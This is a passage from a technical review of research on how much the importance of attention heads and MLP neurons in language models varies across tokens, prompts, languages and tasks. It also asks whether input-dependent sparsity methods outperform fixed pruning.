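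Repeated scores set a reliability ceiling for comparisons between inputs. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the correlations between repeated rankings of input 1 and of input 2. If the errors are independent, then approximately

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

Suppose repeated rankings of the same input have a correlation of 0.70. Rankings of two different inputs should then correlate at no more than about 0.70, even if the true order is identical. An observed correlation of 0.63 would imply a true correlation of 0.90, so most of the apparent variation would come from the measuring method. An observed correlation of 0.35 would imply a true correlation of 0.50, which is a substantial real difference. Recurring errors inflate the agreement between rankings, which is another reason to include exact ablations. EAP-IG and RelP scores on the same examples have a correlation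 of only 0.36, which suggests that the choice of estimator should be checked separately.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences in the active and passive voice, and tested each variant's circuit on the other. They counted a drop in performance as a failure only if it exceeded a noise level, which they estimated by resampling the test examples. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. However, resampling the test examples does not show whether the method would find the same circuit again, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits even when they repeated the search under the same condition.

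Other proposals deal with the researchers' own choices. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. In their results, only the verb-agreement circuit in GPT-2 small meets this standard. *CIRCUS* (2026) varies the pruning settings and reports how often each connection survives. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires proof that a circuit works for a continuous range of replacement values rather than for just one.

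Akhauri and colleagues report rank variance for OPT-1.3B, but they report no exact ablations, no repeated scores for the same input and no reliability ceiling. Their measure, GradNorm, avoids the problem of choosing a replacement value. It also measures sensitivity directly, so random measurement noise is unlikely to explain the result. They do not test whether heads that move in a ranking by sensitivity also move in a ranking by the effect of removal. A useful test of reliability would keep each question the same and change the five solved examples before it. If that moved the heads as much as changing the question did, the rank variance would be weak evidence that the heads' importance depends on the question.

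Akhauri and colleagues trained a small network to predict importance, but its accuracy is not clear evidence that the rankings depend on the input. If every head in OPT-1.3B had a rank variance of 10,000, a network that returned the average ranking for every input would still reach a correlation of about 0.89 with the real rankings. The trained network would need to beat that fixed ranking to show that it had learned which heads matter for a particular prompt.

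## Does the variation follow the token, the prompt, the language or the task?

A head's importance ranking can change when the model moves to the next token of its answer, when the prompt is reworded, when the text is in Korean instead of English, or when the task is translation instead of arithmetic. A head that matters only for some tasks probably has a function that only those tasks need. If a head's importance changes from token to token, it may have a single function that every task needs from time to time, and a model that skips heads would have to choose which ones to skip for each token.

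### Dividing the variance between levels

The table gives invented ranks for three heads. Each cell in the middle four columns has the head's ranks at two tokens of one prompt.

| Head | Addition, prompt 1 | Addition, prompt 2 | Translation, prompt 1 | Translation, prompt 2 | Variance between tasks | Between prompts | Between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 14 | 18, 22 | 40, 44 | 48, 52 | 225 | 16 | 4 |
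| Y | 10, 18 | 40, 48 | 14, 22 | 44, 52 | 4 | 225 | 16 |
| Z | 10, 40 | 18, 48 | 14, 44 | 22, 52 | 4 | 16 | 225 |

Heads X, Y and Z have the same eight ranks in different orders, so each has an average rank of 31 and a rank variance of 245. Head X has an average rank of 16 in addition and 46 in translation. Both averages are 15 places from 31, so its variance between tasks is 15², or 225. Each of its prompt averages is 4 places from its task average, which adds 4², or 16, and each rank at a single token is 2 places from its prompt average, which adds 2², or 4. The variance within tasks is the sum of the prompt and token parts, which is 20 for head X and 241 for heads Y and Z.

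With few prompts, task averages also differ by chance. Head Y's prompt averages within each task are 30 places apart, so a different pair of prompts could easily have produced a between-task variance much larger than 4. A random-effects model can separate real differences between groups from this chance variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses one to separate differences between tasks from inconsistency between an AI agent's repeated attempts at the same task. The same model would work for head ranks, but no study appears to have used it that way, so the evidence for each level comes from a different experiment.

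### From one token to the next

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval heads, which copy information from the context into the answer. They hid a sentence containing a random identifier in a long text and asked the model for the identifier. A head counts as active at a step of the answer if the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is the token the model generates. The table gives the Jaccard overlap of the heads active at each step with those active at the next step, and with a fixed set of the 20 heads that rank highest for retrieval across many samples.

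| Model | Active heads per step | Heads active at least once | Overlap with next step | Overlap with fixed top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

An overlap of 0.28 between two sets of 13 heads means they share about six. Two random sets of 13 from the 238 heads would share fewer than one on average, so a considerable number of heads stay active from one step to the next, though many change. The number of active heads also varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 7.7 in Llama-3.1-8B, which lowers the overlap. If one step has 5 active heads and the next has 20, the overlap cannot exceed 0.25, even if all five stay active.

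The active heads change from token to token, but nearly all of them come from a fixed set of 100, which is between 6% and 15% of a model's heads. Lin and colleagues conclude instead that even a large fixed set misses most of the active heads, because its Jaccard overlap with the active heads in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0.124 when they enlarged it to 100 heads. But Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared heads by the size of the combined set, which is at least 100 here, so an overlap of 0.124 means that at least 12.4 of the 13.0 active heads, on average, belong to the fixed set. By the same calculation, the fixed set includes at least 89% of active heads in every model.

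The yes-or-no score also exaggerates turnover. Suppose a head gives 31% of its attention to the right token and 30% to another. If those two figures swap at the next step, the head goes from active to inactive, although its attention has hardly changed. And when the model generates a word that is not in the hidden sentence, every head counts as inactive. Lin and colleagues used a continuous score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Their score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the relevant facts, leaving out attention to the start of the text and to the most recent tokens. This score also changed during an answer, but they illustrate the change with the ten most variable heads, so it is hard to tell how much a typical head changes.

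Lin and colleagues also masked heads to test whether the model depends on them, because attention to the right token doesn't prove that it does. At each step, they ran the model once to find the active heads and then again with those heads masked. In Llama-3.1-8B, this made retrieval fail at nearly every text length and position. Masking the same average number of heads from the fixed ranking did much less damage. The difference arises partly because the step-by-step method always masks heads that are attending to the right token at that moment, while some of the fixed heads are idle.

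They then masked a growing number of active heads to see whether others would compensate. With five or more masked, an average of 4.5 to 7 heads from the fixed top 20 became newly active at the peak of an answer. Accuracy still fell, from 100% with no masking to zero with 20 heads masked. But one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong, so a model that got each token right 90% of the time would get a 20-token identifier right only 12% of the time. Accuracy may therefore understate how much the other heads compensated.

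To skip heads token by token, a model would have to predict which ones it will need. Lin and colleagues correlated the last layer's output with the heads' scores and found a maximum correlation of 0.97 at the same step, 0.93 one step ahead and 0.92 two steps ahead. Each figure describes only the best-matching combination of output values and head scores, so the full pattern of active heads may be much harder to predict. The researchers also trained a small network to identify the active heads, and it achieved F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.86 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). But the network predicts the heads for the same step from the last layer's output, which is available only after all the heads have run, so its predictions come too late to skip any of them.

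Choosing heads at each step had mixed practical results. Lin and colleagues used five heads at a time to pick out relevant passages for HotpotQA. Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.6% of questions correctly when the heads could change at each step and 39.8% when they were fixed. With ten or twenty heads, the difference was one percentage point or less. Llama-3.2-3B did better with fixed heads, at 42.8% compared with 38.4%. The other three models did better with changing heads, but by less than two points.

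Even a head with one function can switch on and off between tokens. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head on sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one followed fixed probabilities, which the MLP block could learn. After three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character repeated the one before the trigger. When the researchers removed the attention layer, predictions after the triggers became worse than random guesses, while the other predictions were unaffected. The head was active only at the triggers and dormant at other tokens, where most of its attention went to a start marker that contributed almost nothing to the residual stream.

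### Different prompts for the same task

Two models can respond to different properties of the same prompts. Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each sentence about names, varying the order of the names and using 15 different wordings. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, but it would be the first if Kelly gave the basketball. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters according to this order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording.

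Franco and colleagues measured the distance between circuits by comparing both their connections and the signals those connections carry, meaning the directions in the residual stream through which one component influences another. Separate clusters therefore do not show that different heads were important. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for both name orders include the same head in layer 9, which copies the answer. When the answer is the second name, the copying head attends to it because four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When the answer is the first name, the copying head relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

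These descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that fitted them reliably better than random text did. But the difference between the signals doesn't depend on the descriptions, because the copying head's combined inputs for the two orders had a negative cosine similarity. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) similarly found, using sparse autoencoder features, that swapping the first two names subtly changed the circuit, although the features in the circuits corresponded to the heads that earlier work had identified.

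A ranking of heads could therefore stay almost the same between two prompts while the connections between the heads change. If the connections depend mostly on which of a few sentence templates a prompt uses, researchers may need one circuit per template rather than one per prompt.

### Languages and kinds of text

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, scored attention heads in three multilingual models with a method called LAHIS. Like Michel and colleagues, they put a gate $m_h$ on each head and measure how strongly the loss responds to it. For a language *c*, the score is

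$$\text{LAHIS}_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in c}\left[\left|m_h\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial m_h}\right| \cdot \mathbf{1}\!\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial m_h} < 0\right)\right]$$

The last factor is 1 if the gradient is negative, meaning that closing the gate slightly would raise the loss, and 0 otherwise. The score therefore counts only the inputs on which the head seems to help.

Some heads had high scores in every language. In Llama-3.2-3B, Liu and colleagues selected the top 19% of heads for each of ten languages, and about 5% of all heads were in every selection. In Aya-23-8B, they selected the top 4%, and about 1% of all heads were in every selection. In both models, about a quarter of the heads selected for each language were selected for all ten. Removing these shared heads lowered the average quality score for summaries from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 78.5 to 66.2 in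 Aya-23-8B. Removing random heads changed the scores by less than one point.

Liu and colleagues then excluded the shared heads and selected the top 2% for each language. For each model, the table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text in English, where removing these heads had the smallest relative effect, and in the language where it had the largest.

| Model and language | Full model | Random heads off | Language's own heads off |
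|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Aya-23-8B, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, English | 8.36 | 8.65 | 10.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Mistral-7B, English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 |
| Mistral-7B, Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 |

Removing one language's heads also raised perplexity in other languages, but perplexity in almost every language rose most when its own heads were removed. This is good evidence that some heads matter more in one language than in others. However, Wikipedia articles in Thai and English differ in content, which may account for some of the effect.

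In *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021) controlled for content by using the same sentences in five languages. They took an older type of model that translates into English and removed its heads one at a time, each time choosing the head whose removal did the least damage. The order of removal gave a ranking of the heads for each source language. Most of the important heads were the same for all five, but a few ranked very differently from one language to another. One head was the least important of its type for Korean but quite important for French, German, Italian and Spanish. Removing it alone raised the BLEU score for Korean by 0.03 and lowered the others by up to 0.5.

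Language also mattered less than sentence structure in Franco and colleagues' circuits for mGPT, a multilingual model. They translated the sentences about names into Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits clustered first by the order of the names, then by language. Circuits for different languages shared many components but often used different signals. They differed more between less closely related languages (the correlation between circuit distance and genealogical distance was 0.88), but four languages provide only six pairs.

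Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies that identified language-specific neurons. Such neurons can't explain why so few neurons recurred in Li and Subramani's experiments, because all the prompts within each task were in the same language.

A head's importance can also vary with the kind of text within one language. Guo and colleagues found a head in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B that is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Zeroing it raised the loss considerably on code but hardly at all on Wikipedia. They chose this head because it is easy to interpret when it becomes active. Many other heads also depended on context, but their conditions may be more complicated.

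Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured how common inactive attention heads are in 14 models. They selected inactive heads separately for each input and zeroed them while the model answered exam questions in many subjects. Using the best measure of inactivity for each model, they could zero 6% to 21% of heads, depending on the model, and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. The most reliable measure was usually the size of a head's output compared with the outputs of other heads in its layer. Attention to the first token was a poor measure and would have identified fewer than 5% of heads as inactive on average.

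The choice of measure also affected how much inactivity seemed to depend on the dataset. In one OLMo-2 model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each measure's threshold so that 15% of heads counted as inactive. When they measured attention to the first token, the inactive heads were mostly in late layers on the exam questions, but many were in early layers on questions about everyday physical knowledge. When they measured output size, the proportion of inactive heads in each layer was similar on both datasets, though this doesn't show whether they were the same heads.

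### Rankings across tasks

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, ranked the 4,608 attention heads of OPT-66B on 14 language tasks, using the average gradient score from Michel and colleagues. The rankings for every pair of tasks were positively correlated, but some correlations were weak. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the ranking for ReCoRD, a test of reading comprehension, had a correlation of only 0.13 with the rankings for COPA and Winogrande, two tests of common sense.

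The most important heads were nevertheless similar. The top 30% of heads for ReCoRD included 71% of the top 30% for COPA and 76% of the top 30% for Winogrande, compared with 30% expected by chance. These overlaps are hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.13. An overlap of 71% would produce a correlation of about 0.37 even if the order were random within the top 30% and within the rest. For the correlation to be 0.13, the order within those groups would have to be partly reversed between the tasks.

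Bansal and colleagues also pruned heads for one task using the importance ranking from another. On COPA, Winogrande and ReCoRD, this hardly affected accuracy until they had removed half the heads. When they removed 70%, using ReCoRD's ranking sharply reduced accuracy on COPA and Winogrande, but not when the prompts included five worked examples. A fixed set of heads can therefore work across several tasks if it is large enough.

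The rankings also changed with the number of worked examples. On the same task, rankings from prompts with zero, one and five examples had average correlations of only 0.37 to 0.41. With zero or one example, removing any single MLP block in the first 30 layers left accuracy unchanged or better on most tasks, but with five examples, removing some early blocks lowered it. Some apparent differences between tasks may therefore come from the format of their prompts. Measurement noise may also contribute, and it can't be ruled out because Bansal and colleagues don't report how well two rankings from the same task and format agree.

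More recent work suggests that how much the important heads vary between tasks depends on their function. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B eight worked examples from each of seven datasets, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". They distinguished heads that promote the whole set of possible labels from heads that favour the correct label over the others, and took the top 3% of heads for each function in each dataset. The heads that promote all the labels overlapped more between datasets than the heads that favour the correct one, which varied widely.

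Removing the heads that promote all the labels reduced the share of answers that were one of the allowed labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the heads that select the correct label reduced that share by only about 10 points, but accuracy fell by about 30 points.

However, when Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary ones, such as "0" for "negative", removing the heads that had promoted the original labels had little effect, even though the task was still to classify the same texts. So although these heads recur across datasets, their importance depends partly on the labels in the prompt.

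Tasks also differ in how many heads they need. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) put an adjustable gate on every head in four Llama 3 models. They tuned the gates to improve predictions on one task at a time, while slightly favouring closed gates, and counted a head as supporting the task if its gate stayed at least half open. About 26% of heads supported a set of grammar tasks, 27% supported common-sense questions and 53% supported mathematics.

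But the selected heads changed greatly even when Nam and colleagues repeated the tuning on the same task and model, changing only the random seed. Across ten runs on the grammar tasks, 68% to 73% of heads, depending on the model, supported the task at least once, but no more than 1.5% did so in all ten. On mathematics, 18% to 38% did so in all ten. Researchers who compared one run on grammar with one run on mathematics could mistake some of this variation for a difference between the tasks.

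### Comparisons that are still missing

The language scores and task rankings are averages over many texts, so they don't show how much a head's importance varies within a language or task. For example, they can't show whether it differs more between Thai and English than between two Thai articles. The token-level results come from single steps, but they describe where heads attend, not the effect of removing them. Lin and colleagues masked heads in groups, so we still have no measurement of how the effect of removing a single head changes from one token to the next. Franco and colleagues compared connections and signals across separate prompts, but not the rank of each head.

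For neurons, Li and Subramani compared prompts and tasks, but not languages or tokens within an answer. It is therefore unclear whether the neurons that change between two prompts would change just as much between two tokens of the same answer.

To compare the levels directly, researchers would need to use the same score for all of them. They could write questions for several tasks, put each question into several wordings and languages, and estimate the effect of removing each component at every token of the answer. A smaller analysis may be possible without a new experiment. If Akhauri and colleagues kept their head scores for the 5,000 inputs, they could divide the rank variance in OPT-1.3B into variance between the seven tests and variance within them.

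## Does removing components input by input work better than removing a fixed set?

Choosing which neurons to remove for each input usually works better than removing a fixed set, at least when a model skips half of its neurons and writes a long answer. The evidence for attention heads is thinner, because few studies compare an input-dependent choice of heads with a good fixed one. Such a comparison is a causal test of the importance rankings, because if different components matter on different inputs, a model that chooses them for each input should outperform one that always keeps the same ones. The test is fair only if both models keep the same number of components and choose them by the same criterion, and it is unclear whether the best-known comparison meets these conditions.

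### Few components or different components

In *Deja Vu*, Liu and colleagues define contextual sparsity as the existence of small, input-dependent sets of components that give approximately the same output as the full model. The definition combines two claims, that a few components are enough for each input and that the necessary components differ between inputs.

A subset of a model's heads can be enough for each input even when that subset is the same for every input. The table lists the heads that are enough for each input in three invented models with six heads each.

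| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Size of a fixed set that covers all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Model B | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| Model C | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 6 |

No model needs more than two heads for any one input, so sufficiency holds for all of them. In model A, engineers can permanently delete heads 3 to 6, and choosing heads for each input would gain nothing. In model C, static pruning cannot remove any head without harming some input. In model B, choosing for each input removes one more head than static pruning does, but this may save less computation than making the choice requires.

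Finding different sets on different inputs doesn't prove that the model needs them to differ. Heads 2 and 3 in model B might do the same work, in which case heads 1 and 2 would have been enough for input 2 as well. The better test compares losses. If $L(x; S)$ is the loss on input *x* when the model keeps only the set *S*, the benefit of choosing *k* components for each input is

$$\text{benefit}(k) = \min_{|S|=k} \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x; S)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{|S|=k} L(x; S)\Big]$$

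The first term is the average loss with the best fixed set, and the second is the average loss when each input has its own best set. The benefit cannot be negative, because every input could use the fixed set. But real systems have to estimate the best set for each input, and a poor estimate can make an input-dependent method worse than static pruning.

### The two-pass test

Liu and colleagues tested whether a few heads and neurons chosen for each input are enough to preserve the output of OPT models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters. They ran each input twice, first recording which heads and neurons produced large outputs, then using only those. The two passes gave similar predictions and similar scores on language tasks with up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the neurons switched off.

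The result for neurons partly follows from the design of these models. An OPT neuron turns negative numbers into zero, and skipping a neuron whose output is exactly zero changes nothing. Attention heads don't zero their outputs this way, so the result for heads is more surprising. Liu and colleagues found that heads with small outputs tended to spread their attention evenly over the text instead of concentrating it on a few tokens.

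The evidence for variation is weaker. Liu and colleagues checked that different examples used different sets, but they don't report how much the sets overlapped. They also counted the components that at least one input in a group needed, and found that this number grew more slowly than the size of the group. They infer that some components are in demand far more often than others. But the number would also grow more slowly if every input used a random set, because random sets overlap too. If each of *B* inputs needs a random share *p* of the neurons, the share that at least one input needs is

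$$U = 1 - (1-p)^B$$

If each input needed a random 5% of the neurons, a group of 32 inputs would together need about 81% of them. Only a total below that would show that some neurons recur more often than chance.

Two passes take longer than one, so the test doesn't make the model faster. Deja Vu speeds the model up by adding small networks at intervals to predict which components the next layer will need. Each prediction runs in parallel with the current layer's calculation. This works because the residual stream changes slowly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between consecutive layers of OPT-175B. That model could skip about 75% of its parameters before its average accuracy fell, and it generated text up to twice as fast as with a heavily optimised standard program. In separate tests, accuracy held with 85% of the MLP parameters or 50% of the heads skipped. The figure for heads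 is well below the 80% in the two-pass test, so predicting the right heads may be harder than finding them after a full pass.

Liu and colleagues also tried to choose components from the current token alone. They fed the token's original vector, from before the first layer, into every layer and kept the components that responded strongly. Accuracy fell even when the model skipped only half its components. This suggests that the necessary components depend on the surrounding text. However, later layers normally receive a vector that earlier layers have changed, so the test also gave them unfamiliar input. A network trained to predict importance from the token's identity might have done better.

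### Predicting the whole model from its first layer

Akhauri and colleagues replaced these separate networks with one. Its input is the output of the first attention layer at the last token, which already contains information from the rest of the prompt. The network has a single hidden layer of 2,048 units and outputs a score for every head and neuron in the model. The model runs its first layer in full, then skips the low-scoring components in all later layers. Akhauri and colleagues trained the network to predict plainact scores, using 2,720 examples from the seven tests described earlier.

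The table gives OPT-13B's results on the same seven tests, without worked examples in the prompt. Each reduced model skips 50% of its components.

| | Average accuracy | Running time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 55.34% | 2,014 |
| Full model | 58.32% | 2,609 |
| Deja Vu-style | 59.28% | 2,981 |
| ShadowLLM | 61.19% | 2,562 |

Akhauri and colleagues built their own version of the Deja Vu-style system and trained its predictors on the size of each component's output. They attribute ShadowLLM's higher accuracy mainly to its better criterion.

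ShadowLLM beat the fixed set by 5.85 points, but this is weaker evidence for variation across inputs than it looks, because ShadowLLM also beat the full model by 2.87 points. If skipping removed only what a prompt didn't need, accuracy could at best equal the full model's, so something else must have contributed.

Some components may lower accuracy on these tests. For example, Michel and colleagues found a few heads whose removal improved translation. But plainact is badly suited to finding them because it ignores the sign of the effect, so a component that does a lot of harm gets a high score and stays in the model.

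The training examples are another possible explanation. Akhauri and colleagues calculated the plainact scores from the correct answers and trained the predictor on the same seven tests they used for the evaluation, while the full model received no such training. Learning which components to run may work like light fine-tuning, which could also explain some of the lead over the fixed set. Akhauri and colleagues do not explain how they chose the fixed set, so its lower accuracy may also reflect a worse selection criterion.

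A better control would use plainact to choose one fixed set for each of the seven tests from the same examples. If these sets performed as well as ShadowLLM, the benefit would come from differences between tasks, not between prompts.

Because such an early prediction succeeds, whatever variation the network captures must already be predictable after the first attention layer, before most of the model's computation on the question. Akhauri and colleagues also tried a small transformer that took in the whole prompt, and it ranked the components about equally well. The useful information may therefore be fairly coarse, such as which of the seven tests the prompt comes from.

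The fixed set was also 23% faster than the full model, while ShadowLLM was only 2% faster. A fixed set that took as long as ShadowLLM could keep nearly every component, so its accuracy would presumably be close to the full model's 58.32%. ShadowLLM's practical advantage in this comparison therefore depends on the points it scored above the full model, which are the hardest to explain.

### Neurons that never switch off

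Most newer models use activation functions such as SiLU and GELU, which turn negative numbers into small negative outputs instead of zeros. *R-Sparse* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods that need no further training can skip only about half of the MLP neurons in such models, or about a third of all parameters. It also reports that restoring the zeros by changing the activation function may require up to 150 billion tokens of additional training, which takes about a month on 64 high-end processors.

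The small activations seem to matter more together than individually. As Zhang and colleagues zeroed more of the small activations in Llama-2-7B, accuracy on two sets of science questions fell. When they instead rounded the small activations to a few fixed values, accuracy recovered, even with 90% of the activations rounded. Zero ablation of thousands of neurons also removes their average contribution, which mean ablation preserves.

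Zhang and colleagues' system combines fixed and input-dependent approaches. For each token, it selects the large activations and calculates them exactly, then passes the small ones through a fixed, compressed version of the same layer. With half of the calculation removed across the whole model, the system performed comparably to the full model and generated text up to 43% faster.

### Many texts at once

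Servers usually process texts in batches so that they load each weight from memory only once per batch. They can then skip a neuron only if no text in the batch needs it. *Polar Sparsity* measures how the number of necessary neurons grows with batch size in OPT-66B. This number stays low in the early layers, because a single token activates less than 1% of the neurons there, but in the deeper layers it rises towards the total number in the layer.

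That is clearer evidence of variation than the checks in *Deja Vu*. If every text activated the same small set of neurons, the total number activated across a batch would stay small however large the batch. But the measurement counts active neurons, some of which may hardly affect the output.

Batching interferes less with skipping heads than with skipping neurons. Each text has its own record of previous tokens, so the server calculates attention separately for each text and can skip different heads for each one. The paper therefore calls head sparsity "batch-invariant". The term describes how servers calculate attention and doesn't mean that the important heads vary less across inputs than the important neurons.

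For each text, a small network in every layer after the first predicts which heads will have the largest outputs, and the model runs only those. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after this change. The average covers nine tests, including MMLU (a broad set of exam questions) and RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

| Model | Heads kept | Average | MMLU | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
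| OPT-66B | 30% | 57.0 → 56.0 | 26.3 → 26.4 | 60.3 → 59.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50% | 60.8 → 59.4 | 41.8 → 35.6 | 62.8 → 55.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 50% | 64.7 → 63.3 | 52.1 → 47.3 | 65.3 → 57.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.5% | 72.4 → 71.2 | 75.3 → 73.2 | 69.7 → 72.9 |

OPT-66B also skips MLP neurons, and Llama-3.1-70B keeps or skips its heads in groups, because the heads in a group share part of their calculation. The paper describes these averages as within 1% of the full model's, but the Llama averages fall by 1.2 to 1.4 points. In the two Llama-2 models, MMLU and RTE account for almost all of the drop. Inputs therefore seem to differ in how many heads they need as well as which ones, and a model that keeps the same number for every input can't adjust to that.

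These figures show that the selected heads are sufficient, but not how well a fixed set of the same size would do. Pruning experiments on OPT-66B by Bansal and colleagues offer a rough comparison. When they removed 70% of the heads using a ranking from a reading test, accuracy on COPA and Winogrande dropped sharply if the prompt had no worked examples. Polar Sparsity, which chooses heads for each input, also removes 70% of them, but accuracy fell only from 85% to 83% on COPA and from 69.0% to 67.7% on Winogrande. Choosing heads by input therefore seems to help when most of them are removed. But the fixed set was chosen for a different task, which makes it a weak baseline, so this comparison doesn't show that heads must be chosen separately for every prompt.

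### Mixing fixed and prompt-specific rankings

Some methods choose neurons once per prompt. They run the prompt through the full model, then write the answer using only the neurons that were most active on the prompt. A short prompt provides little data for this choice, and different neurons may become active during a long answer. *GLASS* (Sattarifard, Lavasani and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by combining the prompt's own ranking of neurons with a ranking that is the same for every prompt.

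They first tested whether such a general ranking contains useful information. For each of 100 passages of Wikipedia text, they identified the half of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B that were most active over all 1,024 tokens. They then tried to predict that half from activity on the first 100 tokens of the passage, from average activity on 100 other passages, and from the mean of the two. The prediction from the mean had the highest Jaccard overlap with the actual half in every layer.

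Both parts of the ranking therefore contribute, the general average because passages share more active neurons than chance would produce, and the first 100 tokens because the active neurons still vary between passages. The balance could be different for other kinds of text, since passages from one encyclopedia probably share more active neurons than code and conversation do. The test also measures only which neurons are active, not the effect of removing them.

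In the full method, the score of neuron *j* is a weighted average of its two ranks, with a higher number for a more important neuron:

$$\text{score}_j = \lambda\, R_j^{\text{prompt}} + (1-\lambda)\, R_j^{\text{general}}$$

Averaging ranks works even if the two measures have different units. The general ranking can use either activity or the absolute gradient-times-activation score. Sattarifard and colleagues calculate it on text that the model writes from an empty prompt, because using an outside collection such as Wikipedia would favour neurons suited to its style. With half the neurons removed, perplexity was up to 45.10% lower than with the best earlier method of this kind, which used only the prompt.

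Sattarifard and colleagues also found that a small group of neurons, largely the same across inputs, accounts for most of the estimated effect on the loss. This fits Li and Subramani's counts, in which the strongest neurons recurred more often than the weaker ones.

*Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) combines the two approaches in another way. It permanently deletes a share *s* of the individual weights, and then skips a share *d* of the activations according to the input. The total reduction is

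$$1 - (1-s)(1-d)$$

so deleting 30% and skipping 30% removes 51% in all. At every level of total reduction, the combination gave lower perplexity than either method alone. Part of the benefit comes from the size of the units, since permanent deletion can pick out single weights while skipping an activation removes everything connected to it. The result shows that the methods complement each other, but not that one type of choice is better for the same units.

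### Reasoning and long answers

Many of the results above come from multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found that both these tests and perplexity can miss serious damage. Permanently removing 70% of Qwen3-8B-Base's weights lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 87.64 to 28.05. The model still wrote tidy arithmetic but left out a step of the problem. Its recall of facts declined more gradually.

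Kim, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning*, compared fixed and changing selections of MLP neurons in models that write out long chains of reasoning, including two distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They aimed to remove half of the neurons. Griffin, an earlier method, chooses neurons from the prompt and keeps them for the whole answer. It worked on ordinary tasks but lost accuracy on mathematics and science problems, even when the model handled one problem at a time. Methods that choose again at every token did well under the same conditions. Since Griffin already adapts to the prompt, its failure suggests that the neurons required change as the model writes.

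The methods that choose components at every token failed when the model worked on several problems at once. With one of them, TEAL, average accuracy fell by between 58.4 and 67.7 points. The main cause was TEAL's threshold, rather than the problems needing incompatible sets of neurons. TEAL skips activations below a threshold that its designers set using single texts. Combining the activations of several texts changes their distribution, so the same threshold no longer removes the intended share. When Kim and colleagues instead kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring neurons, several problems could share one selection with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

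Their own method updates the selection every 20 tokens, which is about how often important neurons became active again during an answer. It also remembers each neuron's highest score so far:

$$m_n = \max(m_{n-1},\, s_n)$$

Here $s_n$ is the neuron's score in the latest stretch of text and $m_n$ is its remembered score. With four problems at once, average accuracy was 39.7 points higher than with the best earlier method that changes its selection. Some of the improvement over fixed selections may come from the tokens for which the full model runs to measure the neurons again.

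A remembered score can only rise, so the selection probably changes less as an answer gets longer. The method may therefore work by finding a nearly fixed set that suits the whole answer but can't be identified from the prompt alone. If so, the neurons needed at different points of one answer would overlap enough to fit into half of the MLP block. One could test this directly by choosing a set from one finished answer and checking whether it still works when the model answers the same question again.

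*DART-ing Through the Drift* (Tyagi, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates the selection only when the pattern of attention shifts, which it treats as a sign that the context has changed. On summarisation, the method scored up to three times as high as a fixed selection on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary. This is the best case, but it supports the conclusion that long outputs need a changing set.

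Removing activations can also change how much a model writes. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) compared the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B. The reasoning version was slightly more robust on GSM8K, but its accuracy fell more steeply on exam questions because its answers became longer and reached the length limit. Longer answers would also offset some of the time saved by skipping activations.

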